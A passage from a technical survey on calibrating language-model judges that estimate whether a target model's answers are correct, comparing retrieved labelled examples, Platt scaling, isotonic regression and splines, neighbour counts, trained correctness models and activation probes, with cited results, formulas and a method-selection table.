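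Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, also found that examples did not reliably improve calibration. With Flan-T5, adding examples clearly lowered ECE on only two of seven classification tasks. Combining the model's probabilities over varied examples and prompts cut average ECE by 43%, a figure that includes fine-tuned versions of the model. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because the paper reports an ECE above 0.9 on a two-label task where the model was 95% accurate. The model would need to have almost no confidence in the labels it chose to produce an ECE that high.

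Both papers measure a model's confidence in its own answers, not its judgement of answers it is given. Their examples show how to do the task, whereas correctness labels show how often the target model fails at it. Because these labels are direct evidence against overconfidence, ECE may not rise as it does in those papers.

Adding more examples may also make their order matter more. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that models given more examples became less sensitive to order on simple tasks but more sensitive on reasoning tasks. Judging a worked solution is closer to a reasoning task.

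### When the record describes something else

A similarity search always returns its five nearest entries, even if the record has nothing on the subject. Fang and colleagues found that replaying a different test worsened gpt-oss-20B's calibration on mathematics problems. One simple safeguard is to leave out examples beyond a certain distance. This cutoff can be set by measuring how far away examples can be before their labels stop helping to predict correctness.

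Xiong and colleagues found a related problem in agents: the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output followed the old output. The driving agent succeeded 32.5% of the time when it stored every past attempt, 40.5% with a small fixed set of good examples, and 50.9% when it stored only attempts that passed a strict check. Much of this harm came from copying bad attempts, which would at least be marked as wrong in a correctness record.

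Another test presented the tasks in groups of similar ones, so the kind of task changed abruptly between groups. The agents generally performed about as well as when the tasks were mixed, but they could add newly checked cases as they went, an advantage that a fixed correctness record wouldn't have.

Summaries of past examples may fit new cases even less well than the examples do. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares agents that stored only past attempts with agents that also stored general rules inferred from them. Adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and task, in one case from 20.0% to 7.2%. By analogy, a stored note that Model T is bad at chemistry could mislead the judge more than Model T's past chemistry answers would, especially after an update has improved Model T's chemistry.

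An updated target model can make every label out of date without making any of them wrong. Wang and colleagues' agents chose how to use past attempts partly by looking at earlier results, which they weighted by similarity and age. The same idea would change the adjustment formula to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{s\,p + \sum_i w_i c_i}{s + \sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \text{sim}_i \times \gamma^{a_i},$$

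where $\text{sim}_i$ is the similarity of example $i$, $a_i$ is its age, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the old version got two of five similar questions right and the judge starts at 80%. With full weight, the examples lower its confidence to 60%. If their age reduces each weight to 0.3, it falls only to 71%. Wang and colleagues measured age from the newest result retrieved, which works for comparing old results with one another. Here age has to run from the present, or five equally old examples would all keep their full weight.

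If the record includes reference answers, replacing the old entries is better than discounting them. This means running the new version on the stored questions and grading its answers automatically.

### Answers that someone chose to check

Records from everyday use have a further problem, because people don't check answers at random. If $b$ is the true base rate, $r_1$ the share of correct answers that someone checks, and $r_0$ the share of wrong ones, the share correct in the record is

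$$b_{\text{record}} = \frac{b\,r_1}{b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_0}.$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and suspicious users check half of its wrong answers but only a tenth of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the record of checked answers would contain 80 correct ones and 100 wrong ones, so only 44% would be correct. Five examples from this record would, on average, lower a judge's confidence from an accurate 80% to 62%. A record of only the code that users accepted would have the opposite bias.

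The harm from selective checking depends on why people check. If they check every long calculation and few short answers, the record has the wrong mix of questions, but the labels for long calculations are still representative. Retrieving examples of similar length and subject would largely avoid this problem. If people check an answer because they already know it is wrong, even similar examples will be biased.

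Labelling a small random sample as well gives an unbiased estimate of the base rate and makes it possible to estimate $r_1$ and $r_0$. Weighting each checked answer by one over its chance of being checked then recovers the true proportions of correct and wrong answers. In the example, the weighted counts are 80 / 0.1 = 800 correct answers and 100 / 0.5 = 200 wrong ones, which give the true rate of 80%. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic, not from experiments with judges.

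### Near-duplicates in the test

Near-duplicates can make the method look better than it is. If a test question is a reworded copy of one in the record, the judge may be able to look up the right answer. Suppose a judge's Brier score is 0.15 on ordinary cases, where always stating the base rate would score 0.16. If 5% of the test cases are near-duplicates that it judges perfectly, its overall score is 0.1425. Its skill score rises from 0.06 to 0.11, even though the judge is no better on new questions.

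Xiao and colleagues don't report removing reworded copies of their test questions from the record, so we don't know how many there were, if any. Looking up old answers helps in a product whose users often repeat one another's questions, but researchers should report that benefit separately when they test the method.

### Checks before relying on the method

1. Read fifty sets of retrieved examples and count how many include a question that differs from the current one in a number, a negation or another detail that changes its difficulty.
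2. Compare the judge without examples, with one fixed random set and with matched examples. Use recent answers chosen at random, and measure skill score and AUROC as well as ECE.
3. Group the results by how many of the five labels are "yes". In each group, compare the judge's average confidence with the share of answers that are correct, especially when all five labels agree.
4. Reverse the examples and ask again. If many answers cross the threshold for human review, average the two confidences.
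5. Try two, five, ten and twenty examples, and choose the number on different answers from those used for the final test.
6. Report results separately for test cases with a near-duplicate in the record, an ordinary match and no close match.
7. After each update of the target model, label 100 new answers chosen at random. At a base rate of 80%, this measures the new rate with a standard error of 4 points, enough to detect a large change but not a small one.

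## What else can be done with the same labels?

Correctness labels can also be used outside the prompt, to fit a formula that corrects the judge's confidences, to count how often similar answers were right, or to train a new judge. These methods need very different numbers of labels, and some can raise or lower confidences but can't change how the answers are ranked.

### Fitting a curve to the judge's confidences

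Post-hoc calibration uses a set of labelled answers to fit a curve from the judge's raw confidences to the labels. The curve is then used to adjust every later confidence, without changing the judge itself.

*Platt scaling* fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, a raw confidence of 90% becomes 65%, and one of 60% becomes 43%.

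*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the rate of correctness never falls as raw confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers had raw confidences of 70%, 80% and 90%, and the proportions that were correct were 50%, 40% and 75%. The 80% group did worse than the 70% group, so the method merges the two and gives both 45%. It can fit any rising curve, but with few labels it also fits noise, and every merger gives the same confidence to answers whose raw confidences differed.

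A *spline* is a smooth curve made of several pieces that join at points called knots. Xiao and colleagues used two or four knots, which made their curve more flexible than Platt scaling and smoother than isotonic regression.

They compared the methods on correctness models they had trained. For one model with an ECE of 0.146, isotonic regression lowered ECE to 0.034, a spline to 0.052 and Platt scaling only to 0.102. For models that were already well calibrated, a spline lowered ECE by 0.002 on average, while isotonic regression raised it by 0.005 and Platt scaling by 0.013.

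The poor result for Platt scaling is suspicious, because $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ would have left every confidence unchanged. Temperature scaling, a simpler version with a slope but no intercept, improved ECE slightly on the same models. Xiao and colleagues describe Platt scaling as acting directly on the output probabilities, so they may have fitted it to $p$ instead of $z$. In that case, no choice of $a$ and $b$ would leave the confidences unchanged. Their ranking of the methods is therefore a weak reason to avoid Platt scaling.

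### When every confidence becomes the base rate

Spiess and colleagues applied Platt scaling to six measures of confidence across three code models and five sets of programming tasks. Average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

Much of this improvement comes from uninformative confidences all moving to the base rate, which doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", in which every answer ends up in one group whose confidence matches its accuracy.

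The problem is obvious with one of their six measures, the length of the generated code, scaled so that the shortest output got 0 and the longest got 1. Used as a confidence in GPT-3.5's code completions, length had an ECE of 0.46 and a skill score of −0.99. Platt scaling raised that skill score to 0.00. It also raised the skill score of the percentages that GPT-3.5 stated for the same completions from −0.92 to 0.00, so after rescaling they were no more useful than the length of the code.

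Only 18 of the 78 combinations of model, task and measure have a published ECE after rescaling, because the researchers left it out wherever the skill score was below 0.05. In those 18, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05 on average, a real improvement. On HumanEval, the product of GPT-3.5's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 but a skill score of −1.70, where 0 means no skill. It was useful for ranking answers, even though its values were far from the actual chances of being correct. Platt scaling raised its skill score to 0.15.

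### How many labels a curve needs

To see how many labels Platt scaling needs, Spiess and colleagues drew 500 random samples of labelled answers at each sample size, fitted a curve to each sample and applied it to the remaining answers. It could take more than 64 labels to get a positive skill score and a lower ECE, and results kept improving as the number of labels rose into the hundreds.

A rough calculation explains why. Estimating two numbers from $n$ labels adds random error to the new confidences, which lowers the skill score by about

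$$\frac{2}{n}.$$

With 64 labels the loss is about 0.03, and with 700 it is 0.003. If perfect rescaling would give a skill score of 0.07, as it did for some measures on code completion, rescaling with 64 labels would give about 0.04 on average, and an unlucky sample could easily make the score negative. Rescaling can recover more skill from a judge that ranks answers well, so fewer labels are needed.

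Fang and colleagues used fifty labels in their replayed game. A curve fitted to that many labels might have worked for a judge with a good AUROC, but their models' confidences often ranked answers poorly, so the curve would have had little information to recover.

### Taking a curve to another task

A curve fitted on one kind of question can be very wrong on another. Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the product of GPT-3.5's token probabilities on single-line completions, then used the same curve on whole functions. The average skill score was −1.28, compared with 0.12 for curves fitted on whole functions, and ECE was 0.54 instead of 0.08.

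The difference in base rates explains part of this. GPT-3.5 got 33% of the completions right but about 68% of the functions. Stating 33% for every function would give a skill score of about −0.56. The rest is probably due to length, since multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number even when each one is high. A product that was a bad sign for one line of code could be normal for a whole function.

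The adjusted form of P(True) transferred much better between HumanEval and MBPP, where GPT-3.5's success rates were similar. Swapping the two curves lowered the average skill score only from 0.14 to 0.12. So it may be safe to reuse a curve on a similar task with a similar base rate, but checking this requires a small labelled sample from the new task.

In principle, retrieved examples have an advantage over a single calibration curve when the labelled answers cover several kinds of question. The search can find examples of the relevant kind for each new answer, whereas the curve applies the same correction to a 90% on chemistry as to a 90% on history.

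### Counting neighbours without a judge

The cheapest way to use similar past answers is to find them and count how many were correct. The adjustment formula does this if $p$ is the base rate instead of a judge's confidence:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{s\,b + m}{s + k}.$$

A count can use far more neighbours than a prompt can hold. In the earlier example, where success rates varied between question types with a standard deviation of 0.16, five neighbours gave a skill score of about 0.08. Twenty would give 0.13 and fifty 0.14, if they were all the same type as the current question. In practice, the fiftieth neighbour is usually less relevant than the fifth, which limits the gain.

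The method can't check the current answer. It mainly estimates how hard the question is for the target model, so it probably won't do much better than Xiao and colleagues' correctness model, which reached an AUROC of 0.735 using only the question. It could do better if similar wording in the responses reveals a repeated mistake.

If several models each had a separate record, the same count could also help decide which model should answer a question. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Spiess and colleagues tested a plain count, so its value for judging correctness is an open question.

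The nearest evidence is He and colleagues' work on product reviews. Their basic method blends the neighbours' vote with the language model's own prediction:

$$p = (1 - \lambda)\,p_{\text{neighbours}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{model}},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The full version learns how much weight to give to votes among 4, 8, 12 or 16 neighbours, and to the model alone. With 16 labelled English reviews for each of five ratings, it got 37.1% of reviews in six languages right, with an ECE of 0.109. Ordinary in-context learning with the same model got 26.2% right, with an ECE of 0.287.

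Learning how many neighbours to trust was important for calibration. With the number fixed at eight, accuracy stayed about the same (37.6%) but ECE rose to 0.160. The trained layer that pulls together reviews with the same rating improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Without it, accuracy fell to 34.9% and ECE fell to 0.050. The labels were ratings, not marks of whether an answer was right, and the language model was small and old, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would judge correctness. They do suggest choosing the number of neighbours with care.

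### Training a judge on the labels

Training is the most demanding use of the labels and has given the best results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on labelled answers in the yes/no format described earlier. After each batch, they adjusted a small set of added weights to make the correct word, "yes" or "no", more probable. The trained model's P(True) is the confidence.

The penalty for each case is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct word. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the model gives the true probability, so training improves calibration as well as accuracy. Batch size also made a difference. A correctness model for Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.025 when trained with 16 cases per batch. With one case per batch, it was slightly more accurate (81.0% against 79.2%), but its ECE was 0.146.

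The table compares trained correctness models with the larger judge that used retrieved examples. All the results are for MMLU.

| Judge | Llama3.1-8B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Gemma3-27B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with retrieved examples | .811 | .103 | .862 | .833 | .119 | .796 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on that target | .792 | .017 | .857 | .796 | .037 | .811 |
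| Qwen3-8B trained on eight targets | .820 | .023 | .890 | .836 | .029 | .865 |

The model trained on eight targets did best overall, even though it is a quarter of the size of the judge with retrieved examples. However, it was trained on nearly 80,000 labelled answers, while the judge's examples came from a record of about 10,000.

The middle row is the fairer comparison, because that model was trained on the same record that the search used. The judge with retrieved examples was more accurate by 1.9 points for Llama's answers and 3.7 for Gemma's. The AUROCs were close, and each method had a small lead on one target. The trained model had a clear advantage in ECE, which a fitted curve can usually correct.

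This comparison still somewhat favours retrieval, because the single-target model in the table trained for only one pass through its data. When Xiao and colleagues trained it until it stopped improving, its AUROC on Llama's answers rose to 0.894, with an ECE of 0.023. On TriviaQA, even the briefly trained models ranked answers better than the larger judge, with AUROCs of 0.895 against 0.877 for Llama and 0.843 against 0.785 for Gemma. Training is the better choice for anyone who has about 10,000 labels and the means to train a model.

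Better ranking helps when a system shows users only the answers it is confident in. Xiao and colleagues capped wrong answers at 5% of those shown and measured how many of Llama3-70B's answers could be shown using each judge's scores. With the eight-target model, the system could show 30.0% more answers than with Llama's own P(True), and 10.8% more than with a correctness model trained on Llama alone.

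### Moving a trained judge to new questions

When Xiao and colleagues moved the eight-target model from MMLU to TriviaQA, it still ranked answers well, but its ECE was 0.105. After they fitted a spline to 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labels, ECE fell to 0.031 and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same accuracy as the model trained on TriviaQA.

So the model's ability to tell good answers from bad, which is harder to learn, carried over, and only the curve, which is easy to refit, had to change. A company that adds a new type of question could label several hundred answers and refit the curve without retraining the model. But TriviaQA and MMLU both test knowledge, and a move from trivia to code might damage the model's ranking of answers too.

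Another option is to train on both sets of questions together. For Llama's answers, this raised AUROC slightly on each set, but ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.029 to 0.046. A separate curve for each type of question would still be useful.

### Reading the model's activations

The labels can also teach a probe which patterns in a model's internal activations go with correct answers. The language model itself doesn't change.

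Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. The prediction comes before the answer, so it concerns the question rather than a particular response. They compared the probes with the percentages the models stated, both raw and after isotonic regression. The table shows the TriviaQA results as skill scores, calculated from the published figures. A model that always stated its average accuracy would score zero.

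| Method | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.42 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Probe | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Olmo's stated confidences contained almost no information about which questions it would get right, so isotonic regression could do little more than move them to the average. Its activations were much more informative. With gpt-oss-20b, the stated confidences were already informative, and after isotonic regression they did better than the probe on six of the seven sets of questions and tied on the other. It is therefore worth measuring the judge's AUROC before training a probe.

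Isotonic regression produced its largest improvement on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where Olmo's Brier score fell from 0.274 to 0.014. This was also the least meaningful improvement, because Olmo was right only 1.9% of the time, and always stating a 2% chance of being correct would have scored no worse than 0.019.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, collect their labels while the target model is still in training. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that succeeded. The checks also produce a large number of labelled answers. Their method, Companion Confidence Calibration, uses these answers to train a separate four-layer network, which takes the target model's activations for a finished response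 and outputs a confidence.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B after training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The network had an average ECE of 0.096 and AUROC of 0.896 over five sets of competition and school mathematics problems, compared with 0.343 and 0.859 for the model's own P(True). They also trained the same network on fresh answers from the finished model, and that version had an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872. They attribute the difference to the many kinds of mistake that a model makes during training and that later become rare, all of which the first network can learn from. Four of the five test sets have 45 problems or fewer, so the gap between the two networks could be partly luck. On one of those four sets, the network trained on fresh answers had the lower ECE.

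On factual questions, which the network hadn't trained on, the version with the lowest ECE averaged 0.104. P(True) had an ECE of 0.531 on these questions, because the model was right only 31% of the time but remained very confident. The network was weaker at ranking answers, with an AUROC of at most 0.726. Asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often the answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.739 without any labels.

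One could also use the labels to train the target model itself to state better percentages. This risks making the model less accurate, which adding a separate judge avoids. Ni and colleagues tested two such methods, and the resulting models were 9.9 and 5.0 points less accurate at mathematics than the one with a separate network.

Probes need access to a model's activations, which commercial services don't normally provide. A probe for a closed model may be able to use an open model's activations instead, after the open model reads the question and perhaps the closed model's answer. Ashuach and colleagues found that, over all questions, probes trained on a different model's activations did about as well as probes trained on the target model's own.

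### What each judgement costs

Xiao and colleagues' trained correctness model is much faster than the judge with retrieved examples because it reads one question and response and produces a single probability. It took about 0.125 seconds per answer, compared with 2.6 seconds for the judge, and finished the full MMLU test in just over seven minutes instead of two and a half hours.

According to Xiao and colleagues, that one run with retrieved examples already costs more than training a correctness model for a single target. Retrieval therefore saves nothing over training for anyone who expects to judge more than a few thousand answers. It is still attractive when nobody on the team can train models, when the best judge is available only as a commercial service, or when the record changes every day. A new label takes effect as soon as it is added to the record, while a trained model must be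 trained again.

A probe adds almost no computation. Yang and colleagues estimate that it takes less than generating one token, and Ni and colleagues' network took 0.2 milliseconds per response and 15 seconds to train. Collecting labels often takes much longer. Generating the new answers for Ni and colleagues' comparison took more than 14 hours on one high-end processor, although a program could mark them automatically. If people have to mark the answers, 700 labels at two minutes each would take about 23 hours.

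### Using the labels twice

Retrieved examples mainly add information about particular questions and a curve corrects the overall level, so the two should work well together. Spiess and colleagues tested this combination with GPT-3.5 (the rescaled results given earlier). Its skill score was clearly better than either method's alone on code completion, slightly better on MBPP, and level with that of matched examples alone on HumanEval. Adding Platt scaling to matched examples also lowered ECE on all three, from 0.08–0.11 to 0.02–0.04.

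Xiao and colleagues fitted curves only to their trained models, where a spline lowered the eight-target model's ECE on Gemma's answers from 0.029 to 0.016. They didn't fit one to the judge with retrieved examples, although its ECE was much higher, at 0.10 to 0.13. A curve might well bring that below 0.05, since 700 labels were enough to correct an error of that size on TriviaQA. Judging 700 labelled answers for the experiment would take about half an hour, at 2.6 seconds each.

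The curve has to be fitted to the judge as it will run, with retrieved examples in the prompt. The search must also skip the answer being judged, or the judge will look nearly perfect and the curve will make it overconfident on new answers. Changing the judge, prompt or number of examples requires fitting a new curve.

A slightly larger formula could also test whether the judge gives the examples the right weight:

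$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = b + a z + c\,\frac{m}{k}.$$

Here $z$ comes from the confidence the judge gives after reading its $k$ examples, of which $m$ are correct. If the judge uses the labels well, the count adds no information and $c$ should be close to zero. A positive $c$ means the judge gives the labels too little weight, and a negative $c$ means too much, as when a judge sees five "no" labels in a row and copies them. The formula both detects and corrects this error, with only one more fitted parameter than Platt scaling. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Spiess and colleagues tried this.

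### Which method to try first

No experiment described here gave every method the same labels and the same judge, so the numbers of labels below are rough.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 50 labels | State the base rate in the prompt, or show one fixed set of examples | Corrects the level of confidence but hardly improves the ranking |
| A few hundred labels and a judge with a good AUROC | Platt scaling | Can fail on a new type of question |
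| A few hundred labels and a judge with an AUROC near 0.5 | A stronger judge, before any curve | Costs more per answer |
| Thousands of labels but no means of training | Retrieved examples, then a fitted curve | Slow, with a long prompt for every answer |
| Thousands of labels but no budget for a judge | A count of correct neighbours | Can't check the answer itself |
| About 10,000 labels or more, and many answers to judge | A trained correctness model | Needs retraining to learn from new labels |
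| A trained correctness model and a new type of question | A new curve from several hundred labels | Doesn't help if the ranking has also become worse |
| Access to activations and a need for instant results | A probe | May do no better than stated confidence with a fitted curve |
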